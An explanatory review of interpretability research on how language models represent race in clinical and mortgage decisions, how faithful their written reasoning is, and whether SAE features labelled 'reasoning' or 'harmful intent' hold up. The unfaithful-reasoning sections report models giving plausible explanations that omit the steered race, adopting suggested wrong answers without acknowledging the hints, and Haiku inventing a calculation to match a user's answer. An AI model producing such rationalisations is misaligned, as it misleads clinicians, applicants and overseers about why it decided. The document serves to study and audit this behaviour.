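To test whether the feature affects answers, Ahsan and Wallace gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The models had to state the patient's race, answer yes or no, and then explain. The researchers raised the race feature as follows:

z′ = z + α × z_max

Here z is the feature's normal value, z_max is the value of the most active feature on that input, and α sets the strength. α was 0.03 for the 2B model and 0.06 for the 9B model.

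| Model | Feature raised | Change in share of "yes" answers | Outputs that state the intended race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Black | +0.51 | 100% |
| 2B | White | −0.01 | 80% |
| 9B | Black | +0.80 | 78% |
| 9B | White | +0.09 | 100% |

The share of patients judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. This shows that the feature can change the answer, but it is less clear how much of the change is due to race. The same feature is active on gunshot wounds and arrests, so raising it may introduce the idea of violence directly as well as through race. Ahsan and Wallace describe the experiment as changing only the patient's race, but their own findings about the feature make that doubtful. Writing the race into the summary and asking the same question would be a cleaner test of the effect of race.

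The comparison with white patients is also imperfect. The researchers found no middle-layer feature specific to white people. The candidates also responded to phrases such as "white blood cell", so the researchers used features from later layers. In the 9B model, they raised the white feature with an α of 0.9, fifteen times the value for the Black feature.

They had chosen the strengths on 100 other summaries, scoring each one by the share of "yes" answers divided by a measure of how unnatural the text had become. This favours strengths that produce many "yes" answers. The sizes in the table therefore show what the feature can do at such strengths, and are a poor guide to how much race affects an ordinary answer.

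### What the written reasoning left out

After steering, none of the explanations from either model contained a word such as "African", "Black" or "racial". In one example, the 2B model originally answered "no" and wrote that the note did not mention race. With the feature raised, it gave the race as African American, answered "yes", and explained that the patient was stressed, anxious and taking medication for a mental health condition. That explanation sounds like a reasonable clinical judgment, and a doctor reading it could not tell that the answer had changed because of an edit to a race-related feature.

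The models wrote these explanations after the answer, so the explanations couldn't have influenced it. But the explanations left out the race, even though the model had written it one line earlier.

Two studies of medical questions suggest that the problem is also common when models reason before answering. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited exam questions, for example by changing the patient's age or sex, reversing a negation or turning "acute" into "chronic". Across 11 open models, in 72.9% of cases the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. When they changed a question from acute to chronic mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 8B went on reasoning about the acute form. The unchanged answers are less worrying than the reasoning that ignored the edits, because two clinicians found the original answer still defensible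 for 98.5% of the edited questions they reviewed.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 exam questions. They removed the material behind one reasoning step at a time from each question, and only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. That figure probably exaggerates how little the answers depend on the stated reasoning, because a model that relies on two findings may keep its answer when it loses one. The results with hints are harder to explain away. When the prompt suggested a wrong answer, the models chose it 74% to 85% of the time. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of these tests, and the other two models almost never did.

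Features offer a check that doesn't depend on what the model writes. This worked in an example from outside medicine, in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a calculation involving the cosine of 23423, which it can't compute unaided, and told it what answer the user had reached. Haiku wrote out what looked like a calculation, but the graph showed it working backwards from the user's answer to find an intermediate number that would fit. When the researchers suggested different answers, the written calculation changed to match.

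In that case the researchers had a clear idea of what they would find. The medical cases are more mixed. For preeclampsia, the graph supports the written diagnosis. For the man with swollen ankles, the graph is too unclear to confirm or contradict the written reasons. The steering experiment exposes an omission, but only because Ahsan and Wallace had caused the change and knew what to look for.

### Invented patients and real ones

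Steering shows what happens when a feature is stronger than usual. To explain an ordinary answer, it's more useful to know what happens without the feature, so Ahsan and Wallace also tried ablation.

The researchers first asked the models to write short descriptions of invented patients. Each prompt named a condition and asked the model to include the patient's race. The researchers chose conditions that strongly activated the race feature, generated 500 cases for each, then repeated this with the feature set to zero. For comparison, they tried adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes to the prompt. The table gives the share of Black patients.

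| Condition (model) | Original | With feature ablated | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse (2B) | 88% | 46% | 64% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy (2B) | 85% | 52% | 71% |
| Uterine fibroids (9B) | 99% | 73% | 84% |

Editing a single feature overrode the instruction every time. The test was favourable because the feature responds to the conditions used and the prompt included an explicit request for a race. The edit also seems to have discarded the reconstruction error, which may have caused some of the change.

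The researchers then gave the models tasks closer to clinical work. One used real hospital notes and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of the three conditions. Another used Q-Pain, a set of written cases in which the patient should receive pain medication. Each note or case had two versions with different stated races for the patient and, in Q-Pain, different names. The researchers calculated the same yes-minus-no score as in the kettle example for each version, then measured the racial gap as the score for the Black version minus the score for the white one.

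Before any intervention, all five combinations of task and model had a statistically significant but modest gap. If a model gives the white version a 50% chance of "yes", a gap of 0.15 means about 54% for the Black version, and a gap of 0.51 means about 62%. In a case that *MedQA-MM* (2026) presents as a clear example, adding a racial or ethnic description also changed a newer model's diagnosis, that of GPT-5.4-mini, for a woman with breathlessness and a dry cough.

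For the ablation, Ahsan and Wallace used the new clinical labels to find every feature related to race or ethnicity, removed false positives by hand, and set the remaining features to zero, as Marks and colleagues had done with gender features in the biographies. They set seven features to zero in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model.

| Task | Model | Racial gap before | Change in score after ablation |
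|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | +0.15 | 0.8% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | +0.18 | 1.1% |
| Pain medication | 2B | +0.17 | 0.01% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | +0.51 | 2.9% |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% |

The percentages measure the change in the whole score, not in the racial gap, so a small percentage doesn't prove that the gap survived. Suppose the score is 5.15 for the Black version and 5.00 for the white one. An ablation that lowered the first score to 5.00 would remove the entire gap but change that score by only 2.9%.

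Direct measurements of the gap are slightly more favorable to the features. Ablation reduced the gap by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for blood pressure, about a tenth and a sixth of the original gaps, and had no effect on the other three. Ablating race features in five layers at once did no better.

Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five cases. In the fifth, cocaine abuse, it overcorrected and made the model more likely to answer "yes" for white patients. This doesn't explain where the gap comes from, but it shows that the gap can be changed, which makes the task itself a less likely reason for the ablation's failure.

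### Why did removing the features change so little?

Part of the contrast with steering arises because adding a feature is different from removing one. Raising a feature can change the answer through a route that the model rarely uses, or through one of many. In the earlier study *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo-7B, an open model, whether patients with anxiety were at risk of depression. When they inserted an activation for "Black" or "White" into the model, the share of patients judged at risk differed between the two by about 8 percentage points. When they stated the race in the prompt instead, the difference was 4.3 points. The comparison is rough because the first figure varied a lot between prompts, but inserted information may well have more influence than the same information in a note.

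This can't explain why removal worked on invented patients but failed on real notes. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be stored in one place in simple tasks but spread across many clinical concepts in realistic ones.

The OLMo study gives this some support. Ahsan and colleagues changed the gender of invented patients by copying an activation at one layer, and when they strengthened the copied activation, the gender changed for every patient. Inserting the activation for "preeclampsia" from another prompt into a prompt about colon cancer raised the share of female patients from 8% to 96%, so the activation for a disease's name can evidently contain information about the patient's gender. Race was harder to change. Both early and middle layers mattered, and editing one layer had a weaker effect than it did for gender, though editing several neighbouring layers together worked better.

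Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, studied how three other open models encode race, using individual neurons instead of SAE features. Their clinical sentences either stated the patient's race or hinted at it, for example by mentioning an interpreter or a country of origin. They trained separate classifiers on the two types and checked which words each learned direction was closest to. For Black patients, the direction learned from stated race was closest to words such as "African", while the one learned from hints was closest to "Haiti" and "Caribbean". For white patients, the direction learned from hints was closest to "Russia" and "Moscow", because Russian was the most common language among the white patients in that data. Searching for a feature labelled "white" would miss this association.

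Hu and colleagues also asked the models to guess race from the hints. Llama 3.1 8B classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. When they reversed the effect of neurons associated with explicit words for Asian people, the model stopped making this error on the misclassified notes, and about 80% of its new answers were correct. Reversing neurons associated with the hints worked less well, even though these had been more active in Llama. This is another reason not to assume that the most active feature is the most important. They didn't test whether the same neurons affect diagnosis or treatment.

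The spread of race across concepts is therefore a plausible explanation, but the dictionary may instead have missed the relevant information. With 16,000 features learned from general text, an SAE has little room for medical detail, which seems to be why one feature covers both car parts and heart valves. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for the same Gemma models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These explained roughly 15% to 20% more of the variation in the activations than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size. They also had features for infectious mononucleosis and for hair cells in the ear, whereas several of the Gemma Scope features listed for comparison represented words like "often" and "used".

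That makes a medical dictionary worth trying, but better reconstruction might not help with race. O'Neill and colleagues didn't test whether it does, and their training text was mostly exam questions, which are very different from hospital notes. A dictionary can learn the link between race and a gunshot wound or a prison sentence only if its training text contains such cases.

The simplest explanation is that Ahsan and Wallace removed the wrong features. They chose features by label, which Makelov and colleagues had found less effective than choosing them by effect. After the African American feature, the features most predictive of race in the 2B model had labels about interactions with medication or staff, diagnoses and symptoms, age and dementia, and people in authority. Ahsan and Wallace ablated none of these. Their predictiveness shows that features can carry information related to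 race even when their labels don't mention it. They may predict race only because the Black and white patients in the data differ in age or illness, so this doesn't show that they caused the gap.

Two measurements could help distinguish these explanations. First, the researchers could replace the activation with the SAE's full reconstruction and check whether the racial gap remains. If it disappears, it probably depends on information the SAE doesn't capture. If it remains, they could then trace the gap through all 16,000 features, regardless of their labels, and ablate the ones that contribute most.

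Even a successful trace might not show what to do next. If the gap depends on a feature for dementia or drug use, removing the feature could also remove medical information that the model needs. Ahsan and Wallace also point out that a reader who sees a clinical concept in the list would still have to work out whether it stands for the patient's condition or race.

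## Mortgage decisions: information that can change the outcome but appears in no feature

In the hospital notes, Ahsan and Wallace found a feature for race, but removing it barely changed the model's answers. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, report almost the reverse for mortgage applications. They found no feature for race in Gemma 3 12B, and without intervention the model approved Black-named and white-named applicants at almost exactly the same rate. But shifting the model's activations towards those it computes for applicants with typically Black names turned nearly all of a set of approvals into denials.

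### 1,500 pairs of applications

Each application lists a name, a credit score range, an income, a loan amount, a county and a loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a share of the property's value. The two applications in a pair are identical except for the name, which is one of 15 typically Black names or 15 typically white ones. Tripathy and Buckmann told the model that it was an expert mortgage underwriter and asked it to answer A (approve) or B (deny). They blocked all other tokens, so the model had to pick one. They measured its confidence as the logit of A minus the logit of B.

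The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its answers differed within only 22 of the 1,500 pairs. In 12 of these it approved only the white-named applicant, and in 10 only the Black-named one. This split is consistent with chance (p = 0.83), and an average gap of even one percentage point is unlikely given these results. The model's confidence didn't differ significantly by race either. It did approve more applications as credit scores rose.

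We can learn little about those 22 pairs from the average, though, because changing the name changed the decision in each of them. Any of the 12 Black-named applicants whose white-named counterpart got the mortgage could correctly say that the name made the difference. The cause may have been the particular name rather than race, since the decision changed in each direction about equally often. Swapping one white name for another and counting how often the decision changes would help separate the two effects.

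A model that treats names equally can still treat applicants unequally in other ways. Tripathy and Buckmann also found parity across names in Llama 3.1 8B, but Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, found large gaps in that model when they varied the neighbourhood instead. They took 8,373 real US applications that lenders had denied and gave each to the model twice, once with the original neighbourhood's figures and once with those of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. Llama denied 54.7% of the applications from mostly Hispanic areas in New York, and 34.0% of the same applications when the figures came from mostly white areas. Two of the other three models also denied the minority-area versions more often. This test is blunter than varying names, because the prompts state the minority share of the local population, while a name only hints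 at race. The area's relative income can also differ slightly between the two versions.

### A difference that grows through the layers

To see whether Gemma distinguished the two groups internally, Tripathy and Buckmann compared its activations at the last token of the prompt, where it produces its answer. At each layer, they calculated the average difference within pairs:

μ = average of (h_Black − h_white)

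The length of μ grew from close to 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, which the paper interprets as the model amplifying a signal about race. But μ was about 1% of the size of a typical activation at both layer 24 and layer 46, so the signal doesn't seem to have grown much between those layers relative to the rest of the activation.

In the last layer, the length of μ fell to about 8. Tripathy and Buckmann call this a fail-safe that suppresses the racial difference just before the answer. That seems doubtful, because the activations of paired applications became slightly less similar in direction in that layer. A simpler explanation would be that the last recorded activation had already gone through the model's final rescaling step, which would shrink every difference.

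### Turning approvals into denials

The researchers then added μ to the activations of individual applications at one layer and let the rest of the model run:

h′ = h + α μ

With α = 1, this edit adds the average difference between a white-named applicant and the Black-named twin. The experiment used values of α from 5 to 40 on the 32 white-named applications that the model had approved among 100 randomly chosen pairs. At layers 18 to 24, raising α to 40 turned almost all 32 approvals into denials. At layer 24, μ is about 1% as large as the activation, so the edit with α = 40 adds a vector roughly 40% as large as the activation.

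Adding μ in the late layers had little effect, even though μ is longest there. To test whether the late μ was just noise, the researchers added μ from layer 46 at layer 24. This turned all 32 approvals into denials at an α of only 10, so the late μ does contain something that affects decisions when added at an earlier layer. The lower α doesn't make it a more potent signal, because the vector from layer 46 is much longer, and adding 10 times a long vector can be a larger change than adding 40 times a short one.

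The same problem weakens the placebo test, in which Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group. The average differences were much smaller, and adding them changed far fewer decisions. They conclude that ordinary variation between names can't explain the main result. But multiplying a shorter vector by the same α also makes the intervention smaller. Scaling the within-race vectors to the length of μ would make the comparison fairer. Even then, μ could reflect other differences between the two lists of names, such as the social class they suggest.

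A better control for size is the push in the opposite direction, because −μ is exactly as long as μ. Tripathy and Buckmann report much weaker effects when they pushed Black-named applications towards the white names, which suggests that the push's direction matters as well as its size. They interpret this as a hidden bias against one group. But their main comparison is uneven, because it sets white-named approvals that became denials against Black-named denials that mostly failed to become approvals. Turning a denial into an approval may be harder in a model that denies nearly three-quarters of applications.

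Replications gave mixed results. Qwen2.5-14B also treated the names equally, and steering changed its decisions, but mostly for Black-named applicants and in later layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering produced no reliable changes. At the layers where it had any effect, A and B together received less than half of the probability, so the model was no longer following the instruction to answer with one of them. Allowing only those two tokens can hide this breakdown, because even a badly disrupted model must then choose one.

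### No feature that looks like race

Tripathy and Buckmann then looked for the racial difference in sparse features. They used SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, the version of Gemma Scope for Gemma 3, at layers 12, 24, 31 and 41. Each had about 16,000 features. For every feature, they fitted a regression of this form:

z = a + b × Black + effects of credit score, loan-to-value ratio, income, loan amount and county

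"Black" is 1 for an application with a Black name and 0 for one with a white name, so b is the average difference in the feature's activity associated with the name, after controlling for the other details. The features with the largest b, ignoring its sign, differed in activity between the groups, but none of those examined represented anything recognisably racial.

One explanation they offer is that the information is spread over many features. Suppose μ has a length of 100 and is spread evenly over 400 perpendicular feature directions. Its component along each direction then has a length of only 5, because 400 × 5² = 100². Each feature would look unimportant in the ranking, and the texts that activate it most would probably be about something else, even though the 400 features together would contain the whole signal.

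The other explanation is that a dictionary of 16,000 features is too small to include this one. Size can't fully explain the absence, because SAEs of about the same size had a race feature in the clinical study, where some of the notes stated the patient's race. But the signal here is weak and easy to miss. SAE training penalises squared error, and a difference 1% as large as the activation is only 0.01% of its squared length, so an SAE could leave it out on texts like these with almost no increase in error. If Tripathy and Buckmann applied the SAEs only at the last token, as in their other measurements, they would also have missed any feature that is active only on the name.

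A further experiment could separate these explanations. The difference μ splits exactly into a part from the features and a part from the reconstruction error e:

μ = Δz₁d₁ + Δz₂d₂ + … + Δe

Here Δ is the average difference between the Black-named and white-named applications. Researchers could scale Δ's feature part and error part to the same length and steer with each separately. If the feature part turned approvals into denials, the dictionary would contain the relevant information, spread across many features. If only the error part did, the dictionary would have missed that information.

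Under either explanation, the absence of race from a feature list is not evidence that race played no part in the decision, because the list would probably have looked the same if race had influenced the answer through μ. Tripathy and Buckmann warn that audits based on such features could give a false sense of security.

### Information the model has and information it uses

μ is relevant to decisions, as Tripathy and Buckmann say, in the sense that adding enough of it changes them. But an explanation of a decision has to be about the activations the model actually had, and the most direct evidence about those is the comparison of unaltered outputs, which found no racial gap.

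Both results can hold, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model approves an application with a score of 2.0, and each unit of α lowers the score by 0.06. Replacing the white name with a Black one has the same effect as α = 1, so the score falls to 1.94 and the model still approves the application. With α = 40, the score falls by 2.4 to −0.4, and the model denies it. Steering has a large effect here even though the name had almost no effect on the original decision. In a real model, the score need not change linearly with α, and adding a small amount of μ may have no effect.

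The model may have learned to suppress what it represents about race, as claimed, but the invented case involves only a weak influence, with no suppression. The failure of steering in late layers doesn't establish suppression either, because the model's answer may be largely fixed by then, in which case most edits would come too late. Tripathy and Buckmann acknowledge that they haven't fully worked out how the model arrives at equal treatment.

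A lender still has reason to worry about this unused information, because an updated version of the model might start to use it in future decisions. To show that race influenced a past decision, a researcher would have to work at natural strength, subtracting μ once for a Black-named application and checking whether the score moves to that of its white-named twin. The 22 mismatched pairs would be the obvious place to start. If subtracting μ turned a denial into an approval there, that would be evidence for claim 4, that the name influenced the decision through this direction. If it didn't, the model was probably reacting to something else about the name.

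### What a rejected applicant is owed

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give specific reasons for denying an application. Citing internal policy or a failing credit score isn't enough. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any principal reason, even one whose relevance the applicant might not see. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is specific enough.

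The CFPB withdrew its circular on how these duties apply to complex algorithms in May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but this did not change the regulation or the commentary. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports a lawsuit filed on 29 October over the CFPB's decision to eliminate or narrow three protections in other parts of Regulation B. States can also add their own duties. Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan, starting in January 2027, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

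In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in case C-203/22. An automated credit assessment had prevented a woman in Austria from getting a phone contract costing €10 a month. The assessment company told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the information it provided suggested she was creditworthy, although the assessment had found the opposite.

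The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people subject to automated decisions have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, concise and intelligible enough for them to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient, and the system's complexity does not remove the duty to explain. For a credit profile, the court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different data would have led to a different result.

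The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions a person makes by relying on an AI system's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, those affected can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so the GDPR comes first for fully automated decisions. It covers most of the uses that the Act classifies as high-risk. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) explains that high-risk uses include assessing an individual's creditworthiness. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively.

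For now, this right may not help many loan applicants. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify credit systems as high-risk, and Article 86 seems not to apply to them without that classification. Systems that private lenders put into use before that date will remain outside the Act's high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly.

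### Would a list of features be enough?

A lender could list the top four features in a denial letter, using labels such as "high loan-to-value ratio". If the labels were right and the features had caused the denial, the letter might satisfy the American rule. But the lender would also have to be sure that no principal reason was missing because of feature splitting or reconstruction error.

A full attribution graph resembles the step-by-step description that the CJEU ruled out under the European standard, and a bare list of feature names doesn't tell applicants how the model used their data. Features are most useful for showing how a model reached its answer. American lenders don't have to explain this, and European applicants need only a simple explanation of it.

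For an application with six entries, changing the entries one at a time is easier. The numbers below are invented.

| Change to the application | Score (approve minus deny) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.8 | Deny |
| Different name | −0.8 | Deny |
| Income of $70,000 instead of $60,000 | −0.5 | Deny |
| Loan-to-value ratio of 80% instead of 95% | +0.6 | Approve |

The lender could tell this applicant that the loan-to-value ratio was the main reason and that the model would have approved the application at 80%. This is close to what the CJEU suggested might be enough. The CFPB accepts a similar method for conventional scoring systems, comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. A language model doesn't assign points to factors, so the lender has to estimate each factor's effect by changing it and rerunning the application. The result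 depends on which changes the lender tries, and a large enough change to almost any entry might reverse the decision.

The neighbourhood audit gives grounds for caution about asking the model for its reasons, although that would be easier still. Agarwal and colleagues had each model choose from the nine standard reasons that US lenders report. Mistral 7B denied the two versions of an application at nearly the same rate, but when it denied both, it usually gave more reasons for the version from the minority area. The difference was significant in 12 of the 15 combinations of state and group. The applicant's finances were identical in both versions, so they can't account for the extra reasons. The models' reasons also poorly matched those of the original lenders.

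Real mortgage files can contain bank statements, letters and years of payment history, so nobody can test every change. A feature list could suggest which changes to try. If a feature for irregular income were strongly active, the lender could edit the relevant payments and rerun the model to see whether they had affected the decision. Whatever the list contained, the lender would still have to test for the influence of race by changing names and neighbourhoods.

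## Abstract concepts: features labelled "reasoning" and "harmful intent"

A label such as "Texas" is easy to test because everyone agrees on which cities are in Texas and what its capital is. "Reasoning" and "harmful intent" lack agreed boundaries. People may disagree about whether packing instructions involve reasoning, and a harmful request can consist entirely of harmless words. But people often have these concepts in mind when they ask why a model answered or refused, so it matters whether such labels accurately describe any feature.

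### How a feature comes to be labelled "reasoning"

Researchers usually look for reasoning features by comparing texts that contain worked-out reasoning with texts that don't. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied this procedure to six open models and then tried to refute its results. Their reasoning texts came from two collections, one of difficult maths problems with detailed solutions and one of general questions with written-out thinking. For comparison they used ordinary web text. They cut everything into passages of up to 64 tokens, recorded each feature's highest value in each passage, and ranked the features by

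d = (average on reasoning text − average on other text) / standard deviation

The candidates were the top 100 features for each combination of model, layer and collection. Their average d was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main experiments, so they distinguish the two kinds of text.

The texts differ in more than reasoning, though. Worked solutions are full of phrases like "wait" and "first, I need to", and a feature that responds to one of these phrases would also get a high d. In the Gemma 3 models, the two reasoning collections shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 candidate features, which suggests that many of these features track the style or subject of one collection.

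### Adding three words to a web page

If a feature represents reasoning, inserting "therefore" into an unrelated text shouldn't activate it much. For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated it most and inserted a few, typically three, into each web passage. They tried eight insertion methods, including putting the tokens at the start, scattering them and inserting short phrases. They then classified each feature by the method that raised its activity most, again measured by d. The table shows the percentage of candidates in each class for five of the combinations.

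| Model and layer | Reasoning texts | Large rise (0.8 or more) | Medium (0.5–0.8) | Small (0.2–0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | Maths | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | Maths | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | Maths | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | Maths | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | General | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

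In the 14 main configurations, 45–90% of the candidates became more active after the insertion, but only 23–66% had a large increase. Eight further configurations, which covered other models and other ways of ranking features, widened the first range to 43–96%.

Some rise in activity is unsurprising, since the researchers inserted the tokens that activate each feature most and counted the best of eight attempts. A comparison with real reasoning text is more informative. In Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, the least token-sensitive of the main configurations, the insertions raised the candidate features' average activity from 417 to 550, close to their average of 558 on reasoning text. The medians were further apart, at 69 and 144, so a few very active features probably account for much of the match between the averages.

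### Counterexamples written by another model

Ma and colleagues then tested 248 features that the inserted tokens had barely affected. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the tokens and passages that activated each feature most, and it proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. It then wrote texts that fit the pattern but contain no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning passages. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if the feature's activation exceeded half its maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind.

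None of the 248 features passed. One feature in Gemma 3 4B was strongly active on a calculation of how many stickers Jane has left after giving away 4 of her 7. It was barely active on a version that described the same subtraction without "first" or "I need to". But it was strongly active on a passage that used words such as "effectively", "first" and "thoroughly" to describe stocking an office break room with coffee. Another feature responded to instructions for packing china and curling hair.

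This is strong evidence that none of these features is active when, and only when, a text contains reasoning, but weaker evidence that they have nothing to do with reasoning. Some of the paraphrases removed the deliberation along with the wording. For example, a passage in which the writer considers which areas of AI are advancing fastest became a plain statement about generative AI. Some people would also call planning how to pack china a simple form of reasoning. And since Gemini could make up to 50 attempts of each kind and also gave the final verdict, even a good feature might have failed. Running the same procedure on features for concrete concepts would show how often that happens. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a feature may respond to both a phrase and some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning may involve many features at once.

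They also steered Gemma 3 12B with its top three candidates, at twice each feature's highest value. They describe the results as minimal changes or declines in accuracy, but on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one feature and to 20.2% with another. The features can clearly affect answers at that strength, but any other feature might too, so the declines don't support the label "reasoning".

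### Why an SAE might learn the phrase instead

Ma and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty itself favours phrases. In their simplified model, the activation on a reasoning text is

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait", and g is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another, spread at random over k − 1 other directions. The dictionary is assumed to be perfect, with one feature for each of the k directions. The SAE penalty from the first section then shrinks each component by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than λ/2 to zero.

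Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ/2 is 0.3. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.7 but survives. If g covers 100 directions, a typical component is only about 0.1, and it survives only in the rare cases when it is three times its typical size. The SAE then keeps less than 0.3% of the squared length of g. If g covered only four directions, it would keep about 35%. In general, the share kept is at most

√(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

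This shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. They prove a similar result for TopK.

The argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction. If every piece of reasoning shared one, the SAE could keep it as easily as it keeps "wait". The theorem therefore explains how an SAE could miss reasoning that varies a great deal, but it doesn't show that reasoning in real models varies that much. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments, which provide most of their evidence.

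### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features help to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They compared classifiers built on SAE features with ordinary linear probes, which can use every number in the activation. They had hoped that a classifier using a few interpretable features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, and so would work better on unfamiliar data. For this data they used new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

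The SAE classifiers did worse than linear probes, which were nearly perfect and take little compute. Partly because of this result, the team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority for the time being.

In a broader study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion. SAE features at first looked promising for identifying spurious correlations, spotting poor-quality datasets and classifying text from many tokens at once, but simple methods without SAEs then achieved similar results. In a post about the work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that SAE probes did not consistently beat the alternatives even in the difficult conditions where they might have been expected to help. They also point out that earlier successes, including the biography experiment, were each based on a single example, and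 that the comparisons were not equally rigorous.

The comparison somewhat favours linear probes. A classifier limited to a few SAE features has less information because of the reconstruction error. One commenter on the *Takeaways* post also thought it unfair to use the same layer for every task. A concept might need only a few features at one layer and many at another, and choosing the wrong layer would hurt a sparse classifier much more than an ordinary one.

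The same commenter argued that the results matter little to anyone who uses SAEs only to discover features. This defence is reasonable, because a probe for harmful intent requires someone to think of the concept and collect labelled examples, while an SAE can reveal something nobody was looking for, such as the link between race and gunshot wounds in the hospital notes.

The defence is less helpful for explaining a particular refusal. If a linear probe can detect harmful intent almost perfectly but a small set of features can't, a short list of active features may omit harmful intent even though the activation contains that information. The probe's success doesn't explain the refusal either, because the model may not use all the information the probe detects.

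### Active on some harmful requests, or on all of them?

The label "harmful intent" suggests that harmful requests activate the feature, that every harmful request does so, and that the feature makes the model treat the request as harmful. Texts that strongly activate the feature are evidence only for the first claim.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how reliably features respond to new examples of what they seem to represent. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activate the feature and asked for ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. This method doesn't rely on a written label for the feature.

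They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Poor examples from GPT don't seem to explain the low sensitivity. People compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature with passages that did, and judged 79% of the 62 indistinguishable. The figure was 83% for passages that had activated the feature.

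Average sensitivity was fairly high, but it fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. At 0.86, a feature would fail to activate on about one in seven passages that closely resemble its examples. Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce the problems of large dictionaries, also became less sensitive as they grew.

The averages probably make abstract features look more reliable than they are. Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that need more than a few words of context, which removed 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionaries. The new passages are also modeled on the old ones. If all 15 examples for a "harmful request" feature were about weapons, the test would produce more requests about weapons, and the feature could score 1.0 even if it never activated on requests about fraud. Testing a label as broad as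 "harmful intent" would require collecting requests independently of the feature and counting how many activate it.

### What the feature does to the output

A feature that responds to a single word is the easiest to test for effects, because the word is known. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ablated such features in several open models and measured that word's score as the next token. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, dictionary and layer, this lowered the score significantly more than ablating similarly active control features did.

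The effects were often small. Ablating features for numbers lowered the score by 0.52 on average, but ablating features for ordinary nouns lowered it by only 0.06, which reduces the odds of the word by about 6%. Only 13% of the noun features changed the score by more than 0.1. The measure is also narrow, because a feature that activates on "doctor" may influence what the model writes about hospitals without making it repeat the word.

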